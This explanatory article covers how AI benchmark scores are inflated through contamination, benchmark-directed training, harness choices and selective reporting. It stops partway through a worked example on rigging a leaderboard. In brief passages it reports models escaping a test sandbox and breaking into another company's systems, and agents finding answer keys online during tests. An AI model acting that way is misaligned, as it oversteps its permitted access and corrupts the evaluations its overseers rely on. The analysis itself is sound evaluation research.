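# Benchmark gaming and selection effects in AI model scores, and how developers can run their own evaluations

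## What a benchmark score measures and how it reaches a buyer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in real software or simulated office work, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. AI companies publish these scores in release charts, the tables and graphs they include when they announce a new model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that such announcements, rather than academic papers, now largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public.

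A developer who reads a release chart mostly wants to know whether the model with the higher score will do better on their own work. In the chart Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Fable scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Whether that six-point lead would carry over to another company's codebase depends on how the scores were produced.

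### From one coding task to a bar on a chart

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives the model a copy of a real open-source project and one issue to resolve, and the model works on it alone inside a container. Cognition keeps the tasks private but has shown one in full. It uses jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to the error stream, then use it wherever the program issues a warning.

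The grader decides whether the result is good enough. It may be a set of program tests, an answer key, a person or another model. Most coding benchmarks use program tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, uses one group of tests that fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and a second group that passed before and must still pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that also has tests, but adds checks on formatting, on how much code the patch touches and on whether the model's own tests would have caught the original problem. A model judge, which is a language model used as a grader, rates readability. The project's maintainers marked some criteria as blockers. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the criteria it meets.

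Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model on FrontierCode at its launch in June 2026, kept failing the seemingly easy LOG_WARNING task. Opus called the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. Users would see the same output either way, but the maintainers objected because a later change to LOG_WARNING would split the message in two, and they had made this a blocker. The patch would have passed tests that checked only the program's output. The same patch can therefore get full marks or none depending on the grader, and a developer writing a throwaway script has little reason to share the maintainers' view.

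A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, time limits, retries and token budget used to run it on a task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, gives an example from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. In Anthropic's own harness, which supplied the documents as extracted text, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 66.2%. Databricks, which created the benchmark, had the models read the pages as images, and Fable 5 scored 57.9% to Opus 4.8's 48.1%. The gap was 0.9 points with extracted text and 9.8 points with images. Both results are valid, but a developer whose documents are scans should go by the Databricks result.

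Time limits matter in the same way. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now allows eight hours per task so that the time limit rarely affects the result, and it requires fresh runs of every model whenever its tasks or computing resources change. Scores from different versions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable, even if the versions share a name.

Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the "Xhigh" setting. At "High" it scored 45.3%, which *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) points out is almost the same as the best result of Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 (45.5%). Franzen reports that Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at High and $44.70 at "Max", where it did worse than at Xhigh. The chart compares Fable at Xhigh with Carbon at Medium, partly because FrontierCode's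 original rules have Cognition run each model five times at every available effort level and report the level with the best average. Someone who plans to leave Fable at High should subtract about four points from its score on the chart.

It also matters who could see the tasks beforehand. Anyone can read a public test, including the people and programs that gather training data. A held-out test uses cases that the model's developer does not get until after the model is scored. Deng and colleagues split their 1,865 tasks accordingly. They released 731, held out 858 similar ones from other projects, and drew the other 276 from start-ups' private code, publishing the results but not the code. If a model did far better on the public tasks than on the similar held-out ones, people would suspect that it had trained on the public ones. A gap between the public and start-up tasks is harder to interpret.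 Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public set and 9.1% of the start-up set, but commercial code may just be more difficult.

Scores reach buyers through leaderboards as well as release charts. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models on one or more benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* combines nine benchmarks into one index. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks with three attempts at each and a weight of 15%. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has no answer key and ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. On a release chart, by contrast, the company selling the model picks the rows and often the settings.

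The model in a benchmark chart is sometimes not quite the one on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model, with Mythos reserved for approved organisations, but Vonk found that the Fable column shows Mythos's scores in the cybersecurity and biology rows. With the earlier Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead when safety filters detected a sensitive request, which according to Anthropic's launch post happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* observed that a score taken without those filters describes a model the public cannot access. This hardly matters for most web developers, but it may be what matters most to a security researcher.

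### How far luck can move a score

A benchmark's tasks are a sample from all the tasks that its makers might have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to treat scores accordingly, as estimates with a standard error: the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited number of test cases would give. For a pass rate p on n independent cases,

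standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model passes 80% of 200 cases, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. A rival that scores 78% on the same test could easily score higher than the first model on a fresh set of 200 cases.

The margins of error in release documents don't always account for which tasks a benchmark includes. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and web tasks, Anthropic reported 61.7% for Mythos 5, "±0.5 across trials". That margin describes how much the score varied when the model repeated the same 108 tasks. The standard error for a score of 61.7% on 108 tasks is much larger, about 4.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. Repeating the tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty, which matters to a buyer because their own tasks are not in the set.

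The opposite mistake is to count repeated attempts at one question as new questions. Correcting for this can more than triple the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations. The paper also re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant. One comparison cannot establish a general rate, but it is reason enough not to read much into a one-place difference on a leaderboard.

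### The parts of a published score

Luck is one of three things that add up to the number on the chart:

**published score = ability on the buyer's kind of task + gain specific to this benchmark + luck**

After that, someone chooses which scores are published.

Ability here means the pass rate the model would reach on an unlimited supply of the buyer's own tasks, run in the buyer's own harness. The benchmark-specific gain is the model's long-run benchmark score minus its ability. It can be negative, such as when the benchmark is harder than the buyer's work. Luck averages to zero as long as nobody picks among the results.

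A buyer can't tell from a single score how large each part is, but needs only the differences to choose between two models. If a benchmark inflates both scores by ten points, the models are still in the right order. The order can be wrong when one score is inflated more than the other. Suppose model X scores 84% and model Y 80%, and six of X's points come from familiarity with the test but none of Y's do. Without those points X would score 78%, so, luck aside, Y is the better choice by two points.

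The ways of inflating a score affect different parts of the sum. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, raises the benchmark-specific gain. So does benchmark-directed training, in which a lab trains on tasks that resemble the benchmark's but not on its actual questions. This training may also raise real ability, which makes it much harder to judge. Testing many versions of a model and publishing the best mainly increases the contribution of luck. The highest of several noisy scores probably benefited from luck, and statisticians call the resulting upward bias a selection effect. Selective reporting, which means publishing favourable benchmarks, settings or comparisons and leaving out the rest, changes which scores the buyer sees but not the scores themselves. The published scores tend to be those with the most benchmark-specific gain and the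 most luck.

### Goodhart's law and benchmark gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The sum above suggests why: a lab under pressure to raise a score will work on whatever adds points most easily, and real ability is often harder to improve. Nick Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells training data and promotes its own benchmark. His talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes later stages of this process, in which a lab can keep raising its benchmark score while people's ratings of the answers stay flat or even fall.

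Heiner uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for labs training too hard on benchmarks, at the expense of what people care about. Benchmark gaming is a slightly broader term for any action intended to raise a model's score or rank more than its usefulness. This includes actions that involve no training, such as entering many variants of a model on a leaderboard. Accidental contamination does not count because it is unintentional, but it can mislead a buyer just as badly.

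Gaming differs from fabrication, which means publishing a number that no test run produced. An outsider can expose a fabricated result by repeating the test, but a gamed score usually survives repetition because the model really does perform that well on that test. The exception is a lucky score that was picked for being high, which tends to drop the second time. Using a benchmark to improve a model is not gaming either. For example, a lab may learn from a poor coding score that its model loses track of long files, and then fix the weakness. That raises the first term of the sum, and the improvement should also appear on tasks that the lab could not have targeted.

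A benchmark can also mislead without anyone gaming it if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Many benchmarks have weak construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias test, gave results closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests. A buyer who used that score to choose the least biased model may instead have chosen one that was good at reasoning.

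Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are faulty. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as the replacement for an older test, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27% broken and experienced engineers judged 34% broken. OpenAI had some commercial reason to think poorly of the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% against 80.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the June figures compiled by R&D World (2026), but anyone can check the public tasks.

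If about 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, at least ten percentage points of its score must come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix passed. Others tested for details that were not in the instructions. A model can meet such a hidden requirement by guessing well or because the answer was in its training data.

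## Test questions in the training data

Contamination, or test material in the training data, can happen by accident. Labs train on large crawls of the web, so a test that someone has posted online will end up in the training data unless the lab removes it.

### How test material reaches a model

Test questions enter training data most directly when the data includes a copy of the test. Benchmark makers post their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and other people repost them in forums, tutorials and study guides, often with the answers.

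A test can also leak through its source material. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics benchmark based on published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but the reports may be in the model's training data. For coding benchmarks, the source material is the software project itself: the corrected code, the release notes that describe the change, and the discussion in which the maintainers agreed on it. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private only prevents the questions themselves from leaking.

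Synthetic data is a third route for test questions to enter the training data. Labs increasingly use models to write training text, often by rewording existing documents. If one of those documents contains a test question, the lab ends up with versions of the question that no longer match the original wording.

A model may also find the answers while taking the test. This affects the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because the answers didn't come from the training data. In some coding tests, the model's copy of the project included a version history with the real fix. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

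Models can also find test answers through ordinary web search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, the agent came across the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a similar benchmark. The estimated effect on scores was smaller, at most 4%, assuming that the questions with leaks were about as hard as the rest. This is partly because Tongyi answered most of the other MedMCQA questions correctly anyway. A buyer may well want a model that searches effectively, but their users' questions won't have an answer key online.

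### Verbatim recall and partial knowledge

Some models can reproduce a test item word for word. Others retain only a detail or two, which can still be enough to raise their scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models recalled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. They gave models a task's ID and a few fragments of its description, with no access to the code, and human experts compared the replies with the real fix. The experts distinguished three levels of recall: which files or functions the fix touched, its logic, and the changed lines or the tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recall at the most detailed level on more than 18%. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) had earlier reported in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that models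 could identify the file containing the bug with up to 76% accuracy from the issue description alone.

Naming the right file is fairly weak evidence of a leak. An engineer who knows Django, the web framework behind many of these tasks, could often guess it too. Being able to guess the file is still an advantage that a model won't have on a company's private code.

It is hard to measure how much partial knowledge adds to a score on real benchmarks, because the leaked questions may also be the easier ones. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out. Each task offered four plausible values, and only a private list showed which was correct, so a model without the list would score about 25%. Singh then trained two copies of the same model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task had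 a score with exposure and a score without it.

Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the questions. Even though each answer had appeared 64 times in the training data, the best exposed model scored only 35.7%. We can infer little about commercial models from the exact sizes of these gains, because the tasks were artificial and the result depends on training settings that Singh chose. But the experiment does show that repeated exposure to answers can raise a model's score noticeably even when the model still gets most questions wrong.

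### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older benchmark. A model solves a task if its code changes pass tests it can't see. Developers began routinely reporting scores on the benchmark when they released models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

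The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions.
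- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the instructions didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover two other bugs that the maintainers fixed at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them, and the audit didn't cover the remaining 362. But if no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

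A flawed test also makes leaked knowledge more useful. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the instructions don't explicitly ask for, so a programmer who solved the problem with a different parameter name would fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an edit_only parameter "maybe added around [Django] 4.1 or 4.2". The model had learned this name, apparently from the release notes, so it could use the name the tests required without having memorized the whole fix.

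OpenAI had noticed this because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. Some of the passes may have been good guesses, so 6.2 points is better read as a rough upper limit on how much leaked details added to the score through these tasks.

OpenAI then checked the whole benchmark for contamination. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the real fix and the tests, and could try different prompts for up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 might have given the answer away, a second judge checked its prompts in the strongest cases for hints.

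All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for a Django bug when given a short piece of the description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini recited a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that all three had trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions, and it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

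The published evidence gives examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show which company's score gained the most. The same probes found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. However, OpenAI later judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken.

### Text filters and canary strings

Labs usually try to keep test questions out of their training data by searching it for matching text. OpenAI filtered for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This method catches direct copies but misses most rewordings and translations. Outsiders can run the same search only if the lab publishes its training data.

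The Olmo team does publish its data, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues could measure what such filters miss (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text for passages close in meaning to the questions in two programming benchmarks. A model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such match for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a set from the contest site CodeForces. No published filter they ran removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Their reconstruction of Anthropic's filter for Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% of the CodeForces matches and 0.04% of the MBPP ones.

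I wouldn't call all of those matches leaks, however.

Many of the test questions found in training data are ordinary programming exercises, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list. A lab that deleted all such code would end up with a worse model. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on reworded MBPP questions, its score on HumanEval, a separate Python test, also rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning Python than memorising a test.

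Their results on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, are harder to explain that way. They added reworded MuSR questions to ordinary training data, at about four rewordings of each question per 10,000 examples, a rate based on their findings for MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training, even on MuSR questions that the added data didn't cover. A related test based on detective stories showed little or no gain, although Olmo was barely above chance on it to begin with.

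Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that labs can discard any document containing it. If a model can complete the string, it has very probably trained on one of those documents. But the string only helps if labs filter for it and people who copy the questions include it, which someone pasting a question into a forum post probably won't do. It also can't protect source material that was public before the benchmark existed, such as the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which came from public repositories.

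OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers put their files behind a password. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) goes further and calls for releasing benchmarks in a form that people can use to test models but that models can't learn from.

### Recall probes

Outsiders can't search a secret training set, but they can prompt the finished model, as OpenAI did. A successful probe is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test question, because it is very unlikely to produce a code comment word for word by chance. An unsuccessful probe is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have memorized the answer but not output it for that prompt, or may have retained only a useful detail.

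Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tried to make such probes more systematic. Their method has a model predict the next word of a passage twice, once with related passages supplied and once without. The extra passages usually help with unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with text the model has memorised. In tests on 11 open models with known training data, the method gave a higher contamination score to a dataset the model had trained on than to one it hadn't about 95% of the time.

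The method did not work on newer commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the passage. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue it, but text they had probably trained on scored about the same as text from 2026. Lau and colleagues think this is partly because strong models predict ordinary text so well that the extra passages rarely change anything. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, can also hide signs of earlier training on test questions.

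### Scores before and after the training cut-off

Another way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cut-off, the date after which its developers collected no more data. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, it may have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems with their release dates, has shown this pattern for several models. A drop isn't proof of contamination, since the later questions may be harder.

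The lack of a drop in scores after a model's training cut-off doesn't prove that its training data was free of test material either. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on questions from after their cut-offs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, scores mostly fell after the cut-off. They also had a model reword LiveCodeBench's problems without changing the solutions, and the clear drop in scores after the cut-off disappeared.

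Rewording the problems may have removed the models' unfair advantage because they had recognised the original wording. Or the advantage may have remained but no longer shown up as a difference between dates. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because leaked answers helped almost as much after rewording in Singh's experiment.

### Freshly written twin tests

The most direct check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. The best-known example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It closely matches GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that was then a standard benchmark.

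The main difficulty is making the new test as hard as the old one. Human writers at Scale AI produced 2,108 problems without help from a language model, matching the number of steps in GSM8k's solutions. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems with conflicting answers. After a further quality check, the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8k's. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

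Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explained only part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's text, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having memorised the questions. The researchers suggested that developers might also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8k score.

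These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models solve school arithmetic problems easily. Chen and colleagues more recently applied a version of the idea to SWE-bench Verified, disguising the old tasks instead of writing new ones. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. They ran the projects' tests on the rearranged and rewritten code to confirm that it still worked as before and still had the bug.

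| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop isn't directly comparable with the others. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the original tasks but 0.6 points behind on the disguised ones. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a reversal like this could mislead a buyer.

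Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue made little difference. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, although it reached the same fix.

New names could also make the code harder for anyone to understand. In one of the paper's examples, Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, a worse name for a set of query results. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer with the disguise. The result supports the view that familiarity caused the decline on SWE-bench Verified, but the test was small and covered only one model.

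Leaked answers account for only part of the decline. A model that knows Django's layout well will find Django bugs faster, which helps developers who use Django. For a developer whose code is private, the disguised score is probably the better guide.

### When a lab filters carelessly

Olmo 3's training data was clearly contaminated, apparently by accident. Its team used standard filters, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of the training sets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores. Text filters are meant to catch exact copies, so this was a mistake rather than a limit of the method, and the team has since fixed it. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public, so a lab that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without anyone else noticing.

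Olmo 3 Instruct solved just 36.9% of ZebraLogic despite having trained on about half of it. Without a version trained on clean data to compare it with, it isn't clear how much the copies helped.

An accident like Olmo's isn't gaming, but a lab that knows its filter is weak and doesn't fix it is harder to classify. It does nothing to raise its score, but it has little incentive to look for leaks, since finding them takes staff time and removing them tends to lower the score. If a competitor with an equally good model filters more carefully, the careless lab's model will look better on a release chart.

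To remove every trace of SWE-bench Verified from its training data, a lab would have to leave out the code, release notes and discussions of 12 widely used Python projects, which would make its model less useful to people who work with those projects. A lab can reasonably keep that material, but it should then say so when it publishes a SWE-bench Verified score.

Few labs give buyers enough information to judge whether test answers leaked into a model's training data. Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 41 documents, including 21 from seven organisations that release models or benchmarks, and none addressed all the ways answers can leak. They propose that a short disclosure form accompany each score, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. This is often the only honest answer an outside tester can give when the training data is secret. The lab could report which filter it used, how many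 matches it removed, and the model's score without the questions the filter flagged.

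## Training aimed at a benchmark's tasks and graders

A lab can delete every test question from its training data and still train for the test by using practice tasks that resemble the benchmark's. Text filters and recall probes won't detect this training, because there is no leaked question to find. The practice may also make the model better at a buyer's work, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether it has.

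### What a model learns from practice

The answer format is the easiest part of a benchmark to practise. In MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model must answer each question by choosing one of four lettered options. A model that has seen few such questions can know the answer and still choose the wrong letter. Small models tend to choose A too often. Practising multiple-choice questions on any subject reduces these errors, so the score rises even though the model knows no more law or chemistry.

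Training on a benchmark's type of task can teach a model more than the format of the answers. A model trained on many arithmetic word problems learns to write out the steps and end with a single number, which is partly a matter of format, but it may also get better at arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to satisfy a grader. The lab gives the model a task and a workspace, lets it make several attempts and runs a grader on each one. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that passed. Labs call the combination of task, workspace and grader an environment. If the grader is a set of hidden program tests, like SWE-bench Pro's, the model learns to fix bugs, since that is usually how to pass. But the training doesn't reward code that a maintainer would find easy to read, because the tests don't check for that. Graders can also be people, and a lab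 can train a model on votes from Arena so that it learns what Arena's users like.

A lab can even aim at a benchmark when it chooses web pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that joins each benchmark question and its answer into a short document. A small scoring model rates web pages against those documents, and the lab keeps the pages that rate highly. The benchmark questions only guide the selection, so the language model never has to train on them.

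### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the idea that training for the kind of task a benchmark tests could alone explain large differences between models. They don't consider such training cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or ban it. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores.

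Researchers tested 56 open base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining. When trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

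Next, they trained all 56 models on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while the newer ones improved little. The remaining gap between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

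Two further experiments make it less likely that heavy training hid a real difference between the groups. In one, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies then outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and giving both the copies and the originals more practice removed the lead. This shows that practice can produce a gap of that size, but not that it caused the newer models' lead.

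The other experiment changed only the format. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, normally don't show the model a list of options. The harness checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, a large lead appeared. When they scored MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead disappeared. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for a lead that depends on the format. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

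Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, but after equal practice all three families scored about as expected for the computing power used to train them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. The comparison suits a contest better than a purchase, because a buyer wants to know which model will do best on their own tasks rather than on the benchmark.

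The 7-point gap on MMLU mattered little to buyers, because few people need a model to answer multiple-choice questions. The 19-point gap on GSM8K may have mattered more, because the newer models, as released, would have solved more word problems for their users. The older models could have caught up only if someone had paid to train them further. Comparing models after giving them the same training on the task shows how good the underlying models are, which is most useful to a company that plans to fine-tune one.

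Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models that other researchers had trained to reason about mathematics. Their method first teaches the model the format, using only one question with a known answer. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions repeatedly and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common one. Since this second step uses no correct answers, it can't teach the model those answers.

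In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. The published scores came from several papers, so differences between harnesses may account for some of the 27 points. One type of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from the output of a much stronger model. So extra training can add ability that the base model lacked, and equal practice can help identify when it has.

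Lack of practice can also make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly on a clinical diagnosis benchmark at first but were about as accurate as human doctors after practice. A hospital that looked only at the first score might have rejected a model that needed little more than practice with the format.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends training every model on the same task data before testing it, as a default part of benchmarking. This is feasible for open models, although it takes computing time and the training data may be hard to find. Outsiders can't do it for most leading commercial models because they don't have the weights. The models on a release chart have therefore had different amounts of training for the benchmark's tasks, and nobody outside the labs knows how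 large the differences are.

### Practice environments for known benchmarks

Commercial labs build training environments and buy others from suppliers, but they seldom describe them publicly. There is no public count of how many imitate a particular benchmark.

Published research gives some idea of this practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. The researchers compared each task's full instructions with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. They looked for shared text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning, which is more than most of the filters in the previous section check for.

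This is a good check for copied questions, but it can't show how much of a higher Terminal-Bench score comes from the model's familiarity with that style of task. It also doesn't cover the graders, because the researchers left the reference answers and scoring criteria out of the comparison. Their benchmarks include airline and retail customer service, where a gain after command-line practice would be better evidence of general ability than a gain on Terminal-Bench.

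### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine results from several datasets into one ranking, so a lab that wants first place can concentrate on the datasets where training would most improve its ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyse this as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are the candidates they rank. Training a model on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank that candidate higher. They calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on for its model to come first.

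The analysis assumes the developer trains on the benchmark's own data, which is deliberate contamination. The same arithmetic applies to any practice that raises the score on chosen datasets.

Suppose that three models have the following scores on five datasets, and the developer of model A wants first place:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20% | 60% | 55% |
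| Law | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| History | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Biology | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Physics | 70% | 73% | 72% |
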